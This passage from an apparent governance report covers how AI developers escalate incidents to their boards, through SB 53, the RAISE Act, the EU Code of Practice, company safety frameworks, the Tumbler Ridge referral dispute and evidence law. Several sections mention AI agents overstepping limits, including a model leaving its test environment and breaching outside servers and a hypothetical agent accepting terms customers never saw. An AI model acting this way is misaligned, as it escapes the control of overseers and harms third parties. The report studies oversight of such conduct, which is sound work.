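#### When a company's own policy becomes law

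A less noticed part of SB 53 could do more for automatic reporting. Every large developer must publish a frontier safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and what internal governance it uses to carry out the framework. The developer must then follow the published framework, and the state attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't.

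Suppose a developer's framework contained this rule: *If a model under test reaches a system outside the test environment, the chair of the safety committee receives a report within 24 hours.* An executive who held back such a report would put the company in breach of state law, and an employee who knew about it could use the anonymous channel, which covers violations of the framework. The company also couldn't weaken the rule quietly, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, along with a justification.

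The same mechanism gives lawyers a reason to leave the sentence out. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a company that wants to avoid penalties will write that it "maintains appropriate escalation procedures" and keep the 24-hour deadline in an internal manual. California could remove that incentive by requiring every framework to include a deadline for telling directors, so no company would be worse off for including one.

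### New York's three days

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Hochul's office described the deadline as 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

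The Act has no equivalent of California's anonymous channel and doesn't require anyone to tell the directors about an incident, but it will probably affect them anyway. A company that has three days to notify a government needs a fast way to get facts from an engineer to whoever signs the notice, and adding a director to that message takes no extra work. If no director is included, New York officials could learn of an incident weeks before the company's board.

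If the deadline runs from when the developer "determines" that an incident has occurred, the people who make that determination also control when the deadline falls. A board's internal deadline should run from when any employee first sees the facts, as Tarnbrook's does, even where the law allows a looser rule.

### The European division of labour

The EU's rules come closest to describing a board's role. The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show they meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models. Those requirements began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

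Commitment 8 of that chapter covers who is responsible for systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It assigns four jobs:

- **Oversight** belongs to the board in its supervisory role, or to another suitable independent body. Giving it to a specific committee, such as a risk or audit committee, is one of the steps that lets the Commission presume a company has done enough.
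- **Ownership** belongs to executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research. They also manage the response to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring** belongs to an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run the business that creates the risk.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's way of managing risk is adequate.

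The design resembles the Three Lines Model, with a board above the three lines. It separates the people who build an AI model from those who judge whether it is safe, and it gives the person who checks the system direct access to directors. The accord's four layers are similar, but it describes them more briefly.

A related measure calls for companies to promote a healthy risk culture. The Code's signs of this include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, active use of internal reporting channels, and no retaliation by the company. A board could ask for evidence of all three. If a developer with thousands of employees receives no internal reports in a year, either nothing has gone wrong or nobody trusts the channel, and a survey would help the directors tell which.

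But Commitment 8 gives people responsibilities without requiring them to act when a particular event occurs. A head of audit could assure the committee every spring that the system is sound. If an agent then broke into a stranger's server in June, the committee might not hear about it until the following spring, even if the head of research managed the response well. The Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it sets none for telling the directors.

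### American guidance on incident readiness

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is voluntary, so it has no effective date or penalties. A board could turn the guidance's definition of a control incident into a trigger for escalation by removing the word "significant". The practices listed under "Report" all concern people outside the company, so the board would have to name the recipient and set the deadline itself.

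| Rule or guidance | Binding? | Date | What directors receive | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Signed September 2026 | Reports from control teams and auditors | No time set |
| SB 53 | Yes | In force since January 2026 | Employees' anonymous reports and the company's responses | At least once a quarter |
| RAISE Act | Yes | In force from January 2027 | Nothing specified | No time set |
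| EU Code, Commitment 8 | No, but signatories use it to show compliance with binding law | Published July 2025 | Assurance on how the company manages risk | No time set |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | No | October 2026 | Nothing listed under "Report" | No time set |

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a model at a large American developer leaves its test environment and copies files from a university's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is small. The developer probably would not have to report this to California, by the reasoning that state officials applied to the Hugging Face breach. New York uses essentially the same definition. An eligible employee could report it through the anonymous channel, but only if they believed that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the law. The accord's committee might hear about it at a meeting that the company aims to hold by 31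 January, if somebody puts it on the agenda. A director could learn of it the next morning only if the company had written its own rule.

### What five developers have published

Such a rule would most likely appear in a company's frontier safety framework. The comparison below covers the four points that matter most for bypassing management. Companies revise these frameworks often (Anthropic changed its own in February and April 2026), so each entry gives the version it describes.

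| Company and version | Written trigger | Recipient | Route around management | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability thresholds, plus an optional "fast-track" for sudden risks | An internal safety group, then the chief executive or a delegate | Directors can demand reports and reverse decisions | None |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Capability thresholds, and breaches of the policy itself | The Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive role | Reports about that officer can go to directors | "Regularly", for updates to the board |
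| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | "Alert thresholds" for capabilities | Internal councils | None described | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High" and "critical" levels of risk | "A leadership team" | None described | None |
| xAI, August 2025 | An imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Law enforcement | Employees can go to government agencies | "Immediately", for law enforcement |

All five companies have written triggers, and they deserve credit for setting capability thresholds before anyone knows the results. Most of these triggers concern a model's capabilities. For example, a company has to add safeguards when a model scores high enough on a test of hacking skill. The triggers mostly don't cover incidents, such as a model entering a stranger's computer. A model could do that without crossing any new threshold, because its developer already knew how capable it was.

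OpenAI gives its directors the most explicit powers. The board's safety committee can "require reports from OpenAI Leadership", and the board can reverse management's decisions. These are strong rights, but directors can use them only if they know about an incident, and nothing in the framework ensures that they will. Adding one sentence that requires certain events to be reported to the committee automatically would fix this.

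Anthropic's 2025 policy has the clearest route around an executive. Staff can anonymously report a possible breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. If the report concerns that officer, the company promises a mechanism for "escalating reports to one or more members of the Board of Directors". Tarnbrook's rule for a report that questions Oyen's conduct uses the same idea. But Anthropic's mechanism covers only one executive. A complaint that the chief executive had pressed for an early release would still go first to an officer whose job might depend on the chief executive. Anthropic also committed to preparing for incidents such as stolen model weights and to running exercises. In 2026 it gave its board and its trust more say over certain risk reports, which the company writes on its own schedule.

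Google DeepMind's framework sends a plan for dealing with a dangerous capability to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and its examples are councils within Google. These councils may well include people willing to stop a release, but they are part of management. Google's directors sit on the board of Alphabet, its parent company, and the framework never requires a warning to reach them.

Meta's framework contains the harshest consequence. The company commits to stop developing a model whose risk is "critical" if it can't make the model safer. Leadership makes that decision, and the framework doesn't make clear who would inform the board if leadership rated a model "high" rather than "critical".

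xAI's is the odd one out, because its fastest route leads to the police. If the company learns of an imminent threat, it would "immediately notify" the relevant law enforcement agencies, and the framework notes that employees have legal protection if they take such concerns to the government. That is sensible in a real emergency. It leaves out the far more common case in which something worrying has happened, nobody needs the police, and the directors should know.

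### How SaferAI graded twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment by the research group SaferAI, scored the published frameworks of these five companies and seven others against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

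The totals ranged from 8% to 35%. The assessors also calculated that a company would score 52% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. A developer can't get a complete system by borrowing from its competitors, because about half of what the assessors were looking for does not appear in anyone's framework.

The governance heading separates incident escalation procedures from board-level risk oversight. OpenAI's framework shows why, since it gives a board committee wide powers but its urgent route stops at management. The totals cover all 65 criteria, including how companies search for unknown risks, so a low total is weak evidence about escalation. The comparison of operative words above is better evidence.

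SaferAI also marked the companies against an approach it promotes. Two of the people behind the assessment, Campos and Papadatos, had earlier proposed the framework of risk tolerances and paired thresholds that Tarnbrook adapted. A company that manages risk competently in some other way could therefore lose marks. This matters less for escalation than for numerical risk tolerances, because few people would defend having no emergency procedure.

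Since the assessment, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow their frameworks, which were voluntary until January 2026. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February and gave its trust a right to request outside reviews in April. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August, and the accord followed in September. These changes have made board committees and outside checks more common, but none of them requires companies to report a specific event to a director within a fixed time.

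### Procedures that nobody has published

A company may have a route to the board that its published framework doesn't mention. Developers keep security manuals, on-call schedules and board protocols private, often for good reasons. A detailed description of what sets off an alarm would help an attacker avoid triggering it, and directors don't want their mobile numbers published. Anthropic's promise to prepare for stolen weights implies that it has written procedures, and OpenAI has a separate policy for employees who want to raise concerns. One of these companies may already have a rule as strict as Tarnbrook's.

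A polished public framework doesn't prove that anyone follows it, and SaferAI graded only what companies had written down. GM's board papers contained a list of "Key Events that Trigger Risk Exposure", but information about the faulty ignition switch stayed in the company's files.

Companies could clear up much of this without giving attackers anything useful. They could publish the kinds of event that go to the board automatically, the position of the director who receives them, the deadline in hours and the number of reports in the past year. The exact thresholds, the names and the contents of the reports could stay private. These disclosures would fit naturally in the minimum standards due by 31 January 2027, and the six signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. A common rule would also remove companies' fear that reporting more would make them look worse than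 a competitor.

The outside auditors could then check whether the rule works by asking for the written trigger and the log of reports, and comparing them with incidents the company has already admitted to. For the Hugging Face breach, the log should show when the first director heard and from whom. The auditors could also plant a false alert in the monitoring system, as Tarnbrook does, and see how long it takes to reach the committee. That test would take a day or two and reveal more than rereading the framework.

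## What is a trigger written after an incident worth as evidence?

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI banned the account and didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself. Sixteen days later OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that it would refer the same account to the police under its current rules.

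Almost any company that revises a trigger after an incident can make a similar statement. The statement may be true but still be poor evidence that the new trigger works or that the old decision was wrong.

### What is known about the June decision

OpenAI said it considered alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that about a dozen employees discussed the messages and some urged senior managers to contact the police.

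Accounts differ on who overruled them. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that people who were at the school blame Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations. They allege that Sam Altman, the chief executive, ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. British Columbia is also suing, and alleges that company leaders rejected their review team's advice. No court has tested any of these claims. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that on 18 November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn the police.

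All of this concerns the decision about whether to tell the police. Public reports of that decision don't mention OpenAI's board, so its directors may have heard about the account in June or learned of it from the news. If the plaintiffs are right about Altman, one director knew, but he was also the chief executive. Outsiders know little more about what the board heard of other incidents. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, asked the company in September to disclose how it had kept the board's safety committee informed of the events that led to the Hugging Face breach.

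A trigger for telling the board could have read: *An investigator has recommended telling the police about a user, and someone more senior has declined.* Anyone with the case file can check whether this has happened, without having to predict a shooting. But such a rule is easy to write now that we know which disagreement mattered. Before adopting it, a board would want to know how often senior staff decline these recommendations.

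### What OpenAI's claim can show

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that OpenAI had made its referral criteria "more flexible" because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. Under these criteria, she wrote, "we would refer the account banned in June 2025" if the company discovered it today.

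It isn't clear when the criteria changed. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) implies that OpenAI lowered the threshold after the shooting. But O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of the work came before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force by December, OpenAI had about two months to recheck accounts it had already banned, but it had no such chance if they took effect after the shooting on 10 February. Dated copies of each version would show when the criteria changed.

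The claim has some value because it tells the Canadian police what to expect, and anyone can cite the letter if OpenAI doesn't report a similar account. But the promise is voluntary, and The Next Web points out that the company can reverse the changes at any time.

The claim cannot show that the criteria work. Whoever applied them to the account in February already knew what its owner had done, and flexible criteria leave much to the judgment of the person applying them. O'Leary herself attributed the result partly to "the benefit of our continued learnings". Outsiders can't repeat the exercise. OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the chat records (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), and McIntyre reports that its lawyers are trying to keep thousands of messages out of public view. An American journalist has revealed some of the conversations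 (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). A fair check would need all the information the reviewers could see in June 2025 and would have to exclude anything learned later.

### Three new rules that all catch the known case

Suppose a chatbot company reviewed 10,000 flagged accounts last year. Twenty belonged to people who went on to seriously hurt someone, which is probably a far higher rate than in real life. One of the twenty is a notorious case that the company's old rule missed. The company is considering three rules to replace it.

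| Rule for telling the police | Catches the notorious case | Catches among the other 19 | False alarms | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule: the user states a target, a means and a time | No | 6 | 40 | 13% |
| Patch: the old rule, plus any account that closely resembles the notorious one | Yes | 6 | 41 | 15% |
| Dragnet: any account that describes gun violence on two or more days | Yes | 13 | 2,400 | 0.6% |
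| Broader rule: repeated descriptions of violence, plus one sign of real preparation | Yes | 11 | 240 | 5% |

Under any of the three new rules, the company can truthfully announce that it would refer the notorious account today. The patch is no better than the old rule at finding anyone else, and the dragnet would send police to 2,400 people who were never going to hurt anybody. The broader rule catches twelve dangerous users instead of six, but it also raises 200 more false alarms. That may well be worth it, but nobody could tell from the notorious case alone.

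A result is evidence that a rule is good only if it is more likely when the rule is good than when it is poor. The patch and the broader rule are both certain to catch the notorious case because they were written to catch it, so catching it is no reason to prefer either. But for a dangerous user whose case nobody consulted, the broader rule has an 11 in 19 chance of catching them and the patch has a 6 in 19 chance, so a catch favours the broader rule by about 1.8 to 1. Five such catches in a row would favour it by about 20 to 1.

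False alarms harm people. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by Edelson PC, the law firm that now represents the Tumbler Ridge victims, relays OpenAI's argument that too many referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers turn up unannounced. OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't report how many referrals led to charges or how many users they were drawn from.

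One case that OpenAI cited shows why such figures are hard to interpret. Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his eight-year-old son. He denies it, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child or put an innocent man in jail, and it is often impossible to tell which when police step in and no attack follows.

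Old cases that the company never referred don't have this problem, because nobody intervened. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Solomon asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Altman agreed to review earlier cases under the new standards. If OpenAI published how many users in those cases it would now refer, and how many of them had gone on to hurt someone, its claim about the one account would hardly matter. OpenAI's first safety report is due in early 2027, but Rijo found no commitment to include particular figures.

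### Judging a war and a flood after the fact

People who know how an event turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. When Fischhoff told another group that the British had won and asked how likely that had been, given the passage, their average estimate was 57%.

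False endings also raised people's estimates, so the facts in the passage did not account for the difference. People who heard that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38%, compared with 21% for people who heard no ending. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome, and they still rated it as more likely.

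Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested the same effect on a decision about a precaution in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants considered whether a city should pay for an operator to watch a drawbridge through the winter to reduce the risk of a flood. One group saw the evidence as if at a hearing before the winter, and 24% wanted the city to pay. Another group saw matching evidence as if at a trial after a flood had damaged a neighbour's property, and 57% found the city negligent for not paying. A third group also heard a warning about hindsight, which made no significant difference.

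Some of this shift could be reasonable. Suppose an official thinks the yearly chance of a flood is equally likely to be 5% or 20%, which averages 12.5%. After a flood, the higher figure is four times as likely as the lower one, so the average rises to 17%. Someone planning for next winter should use 17%, but someone judging last winter's decision should use 12.5%, because that was the official's estimate at the time. The experiments suggest that people find it very hard to return to the earlier number.

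These were also written exercises in which nobody's home or job was at stake. Guilbault and colleagues pooled 95 studies of hindsight bias in 2004 and found a fairly modest effect on average, so the jump from 24% to 57% can't be used as a correction factor for real trials. But it suggests that telling a board or a jury to ignore the outcome won't be enough to remove the bias.

Evidence from before the outcome is much more useful for judging whether the danger was visible than any rule the company wrote afterwards. If the *Journal*'s account is right, some OpenAI employees wanted to call the police in June 2025, before anyone knew what would happen in February. Their recommendation suggests that the danger was visible, but it isn't conclusive, because the same reviewers may have recommended calling the police about many users who did nothing. Their record on those other cases would show how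 reliable their judgment was.

The same care applies to OpenAI's critics. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026, when it already knew the outcome, that published details "strongly suggest" that the Hugging Face breach was foreseeable and avoidable. Its best evidence dates from 27 June, weeks before the breach became public, when OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". This shows what the responders had noticed, but whether their advice was reasonable depends on how often similar activity had turned out to be harmless.

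### Preventing, judging and defending

Suppose that in June 2027, three months after release, Clerk accepts a payment plan on a tax office's website. The plan commits a bakery to a penalty it could have contested. None of Tarnbrook's triggers covers this, so a week later the board adopts a new one: *Clerk has accepted terms on an outside site that the customer has not seen.*

The new trigger is justified as a way to prevent the next incident, because Tarnbrook has learned about a danger and would be foolish to ignore it. Nobody has to show that the old list was careless, and the board can adopt the trigger before testing is finished, provided that the testing is completed.

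The trigger is weak evidence for judging what happened in June. The head of engineering could not have broken a rule that did not exist. Writing the rule took the board only a week, but that doesn't show that anyone should have thought of it in March. If two customers had complained in April about terms they never saw, those complaints would be a fair basis for criticism, and the new trigger might help an investigator find them.

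The trigger is suspect as evidence when the company uses it to defend itself. Tarnbrook might tell the bakery's lawyer that it "has a trigger for exactly this" without mentioning when the board approved it. It might also define "terms" so that the April complaints never qualified. Someone who writes a rule after the event knows which wording will clear the company, and even an honest person will find that wording more natural than they would have in March.

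A rule written after an incident is easier to judge when there is an earlier written promise to compare it with. OpenAI's main safety framework, dated April 2025, envisaged a further update before any model reached the "critical" level of capability. Not For Private Gain reports that the company later designated its Astra model as critical for hacking without first making that update, and that it announced new safeguards in August 2026 only after the Hugging Face breach. The group objects that OpenAI was revising the framework in response to an incident when it should have done so beforehand. That criticism doesn't rely on hindsight, because OpenAI's own framework had already put the update first.

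### What American courts do with a late remedy

Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, if a measure taken after an injury would have made that injury less likely, the injured person can't use it to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule's official notes give two reasons. A repair proves little about past fault, and here the notes quote an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before". People might also put off repairs if each one counted as an admission of fault. Most states have a similar rule.

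Under the rule's exceptions, a court may admit the later measure for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. If OpenAI argued that a lower threshold would be unworkable, the Tumbler Ridge families could try to rebut that with the company's 200 referrals in one quarter. Courts disagree about whether the rule also protects the internal review that led to a change.

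The date OpenAI adopted the criteria matters even more, because Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm. It would not stop the families from using criteria adopted in, say, November 2025. Their cases are in federal court, where the rule applies, so what a jury hears could depend on the exact date behind the phrase "several months ago."

A company that wants to rely on its own records must overcome the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom when someone offers them as proof that they are true. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone who knew about the event, or who relied on a person who did, must have made the record at or near the time of the event. The company must keep such records in the ordinary course of its work and make them as a regular practice. The other side can still object that the circumstances make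 the record untrustworthy.

Tarnbrook's daily log could meet these conditions, but a memo its lawyers assembled in July about what the testers had understood in March probably couldn't. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), which applied an earlier version of the rule, the US Supreme Court refused to let a railway use its dead driver's account of a crash. The railway regularly took such statements, but the court thought they were mainly useful for fighting lawsuits rather than running trains. A company's own statements are not hearsay when its opponent offers them, so sloppy records hurt the company more than the person suing it. The bakery, for example, would not need the exception to use Tarnbrook's records against it.

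### Delaware narrows what shareholders can see

Shareholders of a Delaware company can inspect some of its records before they sue, and the Blue Bell shareholder built his complaint on records obtained this way. Delaware limited this right in March 2025, and the law now defines "books and records" as a list of mostly formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took. Emails between engineers are not on the list. A judge can order a company to produce other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential.

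A shareholder can find out whether a trigger existed, and when, mainly from the board's papers. If Tarnbrook's directors approve a trigger at a recorded meeting, the minutes prove it. But a shareholder may never see a trigger that the head of engineering keeps in a shared folder, even when that trigger would help the company.

The change also gives companies some reason to keep quiet, because shareholders now have a harder time discovering a warning that stops below the board than one that reaches it. Even a report that reaches the directors may arguably fall outside the list if they take no action on it. Tarnbrook avoids that second problem because Oyen's committee has to decide in writing on every report. The limits don't affect people like the Tumbler Ridge families, who can demand emails and logs through ordinary discovery if a judge lets their lawsuits go ahead.

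### Proving that the trigger came first

Tarnbrook already numbers each version of a trigger and keeps the old ones. To convince an outsider, it needs evidence that nobody at the company could have produced later.

| Evidence | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Board minutes with the full wording attached | The directors approved this text on this date | Whether anyone used it |
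| Version history with reasons for each change | Which wording applied on the day of the incident | Whether the stated reasons were the real ones |
| Tamper-evident storage | Nobody has altered the file since a given date | Whether the file was accurate to begin with |
| Log of alerts and non-alerts | The trigger was running, and how it treated other events | Events that the log never captured |

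Tamper-evident storage usually relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly write another file with the same one. Each new entry in Tarnbrook's log includes the previous entry's hash, so altering an entry from March would change every hash after it. The company could still rebuild the whole chain in secret, so the company secretary sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every Friday. The auditor learns nothing about the log's contents but can later confirm that the entries up to that date have not changed.

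This method has a loophole. Tarnbrook could write ten versions of a trigger in March, send the auditor a hash of each, and after an incident produce only the one that looks best. All ten would have real dates, so the auditor also needs to know which version is in force. Tarnbrook therefore sends the version number and the date of the board's vote with each hash.

Companies tend to forget to log the checks that raise no alert. Suppose a log shows only the four times that a trigger fired. A sceptic can't tell whether the program ran all year or somebody switched it on the day before the first alert. If the log also shows 200,000 runs checked in May, with the version number beside each result, the trigger was plainly working in May. Another rule of evidence, 803(7), lets a party use the absence of an entry to show that something did not happen, if the company regularly recorded such things.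 That can help Tarnbrook, but a week missing from its log will look much worse than the same lack of records would at a company that kept no log.

### Testing a revised trigger on cases its authors haven't seen

A rule fitted to one case can be tested by trying it on others. People who build statistical models set aside part of their data for this before they begin, and a board can ask for some incidents to be set aside before the trigger is written.

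Tarnbrook's company secretary collects 60 past runs in which something went wrong, from complaints, near misses and audit findings. She adds 200,000 ordinary runs, splits everything at random into two halves, and locks one away. The engineers may study only the other half. When they are satisfied with the new trigger about accepting terms, she records its hash, so that nobody can change the wording later without detection, and tests the trigger on the locked half.

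| | Open half | Locked half |
|---|---|---|
| Problem runs caught | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Ordinary runs flagged | 4 of 100,000 | 12 of 100,000 |

The honest figure is 50%, though the engineers will be tempted to report 80%. With only 30 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%. At Clerk's normal volume, the trigger would also raise about 24 false alarms a month, which is too many for the chair, so its alerts would have to go through the analyst first. The trigger is still useful, because it would catch half of a kind of incident that Tarnbrook previously missed completely.

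Tarnbrook can use the locked half of the cases for only one test. If the engineers see the result, change the wording and try again, they are fitting the trigger to those cases too. Tarnbrook then has to wait for new incidents to test the trigger again. In the meantime, it can run the old and new versions side by side on live traffic and compare what each one flags.

Any case that needs human judgment should also go to someone who doesn't know how it ended. The secretary removes everything in each file that came after the moment when staff had to decide. She leaves out the bakery, because everyone at Tarnbrook would recognise it. A similar test of OpenAI's referral criteria would omit the Tumbler Ridge account and mix users who later turned violent with a much larger number who didn't. Reviewers from outside the company would then decide which to refer.

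A company with few incidents of its own can test its trigger on public cases, such as the ten that Gomez and colleagues used. One of the three cases they discarded is Tumbler Ridge. They could easily have added a criterion that caught such a famous case, and their other results are more believable because they reported the miss instead. A board should be suspicious of any revised trigger with a perfect score on past incidents.

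### Does writing it down create liability?

A company's lawyers may object that writing a trigger in advance creates more legal risk than waiting for an incident. If Tarnbrook promises to report within 24 hours and takes 30, the bakery's lawyer can easily ask the jury why Tarnbrook broke its own rule. A company without a written rule can argue that it acted reasonably in the circumstances. Rule 407 strengthens the objection because it can exclude a trigger from evidence only if the trigger was written after the harm.

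The lawyers are right about that, although courts in many states treat a breach of internal policy as some evidence of negligence, not as negligence in itself. Having no written trigger is also worse than it sounds, because the jury still has to decide what was reasonable, and will decide after the flood, when far more people think the precaution was obviously worth taking. A document written before the flood that records the board's reasons and its estimate of false alarms is one of the few things that can show jurors how the choice looked at the time.

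OpenAI's public defence to the Tumbler Ridge families is that the account did not meet the threshold for calling the police. The strength of that defence depends on proof of what the threshold was in June 2025 and how the company applied it to other users that month. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out criteria and stages of review in some detail, but OpenAI published it in April 2026, ten months after the decision not to call the police.

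The objection is strongest when a company doesn't expect to follow its own rule. A 24-hour deadline that staff regularly miss is worse in court than a 72-hour one they meet, and it misleads directors who expect to hear within a day. Tarnbrook's lawyers could usefully argue for fewer triggers and longer deadlines, so that the company can keep every promise even on a bad weekend. Writing nothing down would protect the company from one kind of question at trial, but the tester who sees Clerk's next mistake would have no rule requiring her to report it.

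## What can directors do with a report, and what if they do nothing?

A written trigger obliges Tarnbrook's tester to send a report, but it doesn't ensure that the directors respond sensibly. Suppose Oyen has just received the message about the eleven stray applications, three weeks before Clerk's release. She works for Tarnbrook a few days a month and can't read most of the log. The chief executive is already on the phone, explaining that engineers have fixed the problem. Her response shouldn't depend on how persuasive he is, so the board wrote down the steps beforehand.

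### From acknowledgement to written reasons

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Oyen, or Pryce if she doesn't | One day during testing, four hours after release |
| Preserve the records | Company secretary and head of audit | Same day |
| Hear the tester in private | Oyen and Pryce | Day 2 |
| Get independent technical advice | An engineer from outside the company | Day 4 |
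| Decide, with written reasons | Risk committee | Day 5 |

Evidence needs to be saved early because companies destroy it without meaning to. Systems delete logs automatically after a set number of days, the supplier replaces the model behind Clerk, and the engineer who repairs the network setting erases the faulty one. The company secretary therefore suspends automatic deletion and saves the log, the old settings, Clerk's instructions and the model's version number. If Clerk is still doing damage, the engineers stop it first and write down what they changed.

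No executive attends the tester's hearing. Oyen asks her what she saw and whether anything like it has happened before. The second question may be more valuable, since she might remember two similar cases from before the trigger existed. Oyen then separately hears the head of engineering, who may be right that the problem was trivial. If the committee never asked him, it would find that out too late.

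Tarnbrook signs its contract with the outside engineer before any incident, because agreeing on fees, confidentiality and access to the logs could easily use up the five days. She is asked only whether Clerk could reach a live website by another route, and she has to list what she couldn't check. The evaluators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues call often unreliable. Directors should know when the advice they receive relies on analysis done this way.

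The committee can let the release go ahead, attach conditions, postpone it, or order more investigation with a deadline. Once Clerk is on sale, the default until the committee decides is a partial stop, in which Clerk still fills in forms but the customer has to submit them. A full stop would be too harsh, because a customer might have a tax return due that night.

The written reasons fit on a page. They record the facts, the choice, any director who disagreed, and what new evidence would reopen the question. The tester gets a copy with the confidential parts removed, since otherwise she can't tell whether the directors considered her report and declined to act or never saw it. The page also protects the directors, who could be liable for knowingly ignoring a red flag.

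### Powers short of dismissal

A board has wide legal powers, but a committee generally has only those that the board gives it. Before testing began, Tarnbrook's board passed a resolution that lets the risk committee suspend Clerk without the full board's approval. Without that resolution, Oyen would have to assemble all seven directors to stop a release that one of them had promised to investors. The full board can lift the suspension, but only by a recorded vote.

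Somebody also has to be able to carry out the order. Twice a year, Oyen sends a written instruction to switch a test copy of Clerk to the partial stop, and the company secretary times the switch. Other companies may be less prepared. In the IBM survey, 29% of executives said that managing more autonomous agents by 2027 would require a way to halt agent activity immediately across the whole organisation.

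Directors can order an investigation, which works best when the investigators report to the committee, can interview anyone, and have not recently worked for the company. Directors can also overrule a single decision by an executive without removing that person. Replacing the chief executive is the last resort. Directors who have not prepared milder options like these may tolerate too much for too long and then replace the chief executive in a hurry.

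### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI had six directors in November 2023. Three worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner were outside directors. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman because, in the board's words, he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit that day.

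Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told directors that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2023, two executives told the directors about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before.

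In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever conceded that he had relied on second-hand knowledge that called for further investigation.

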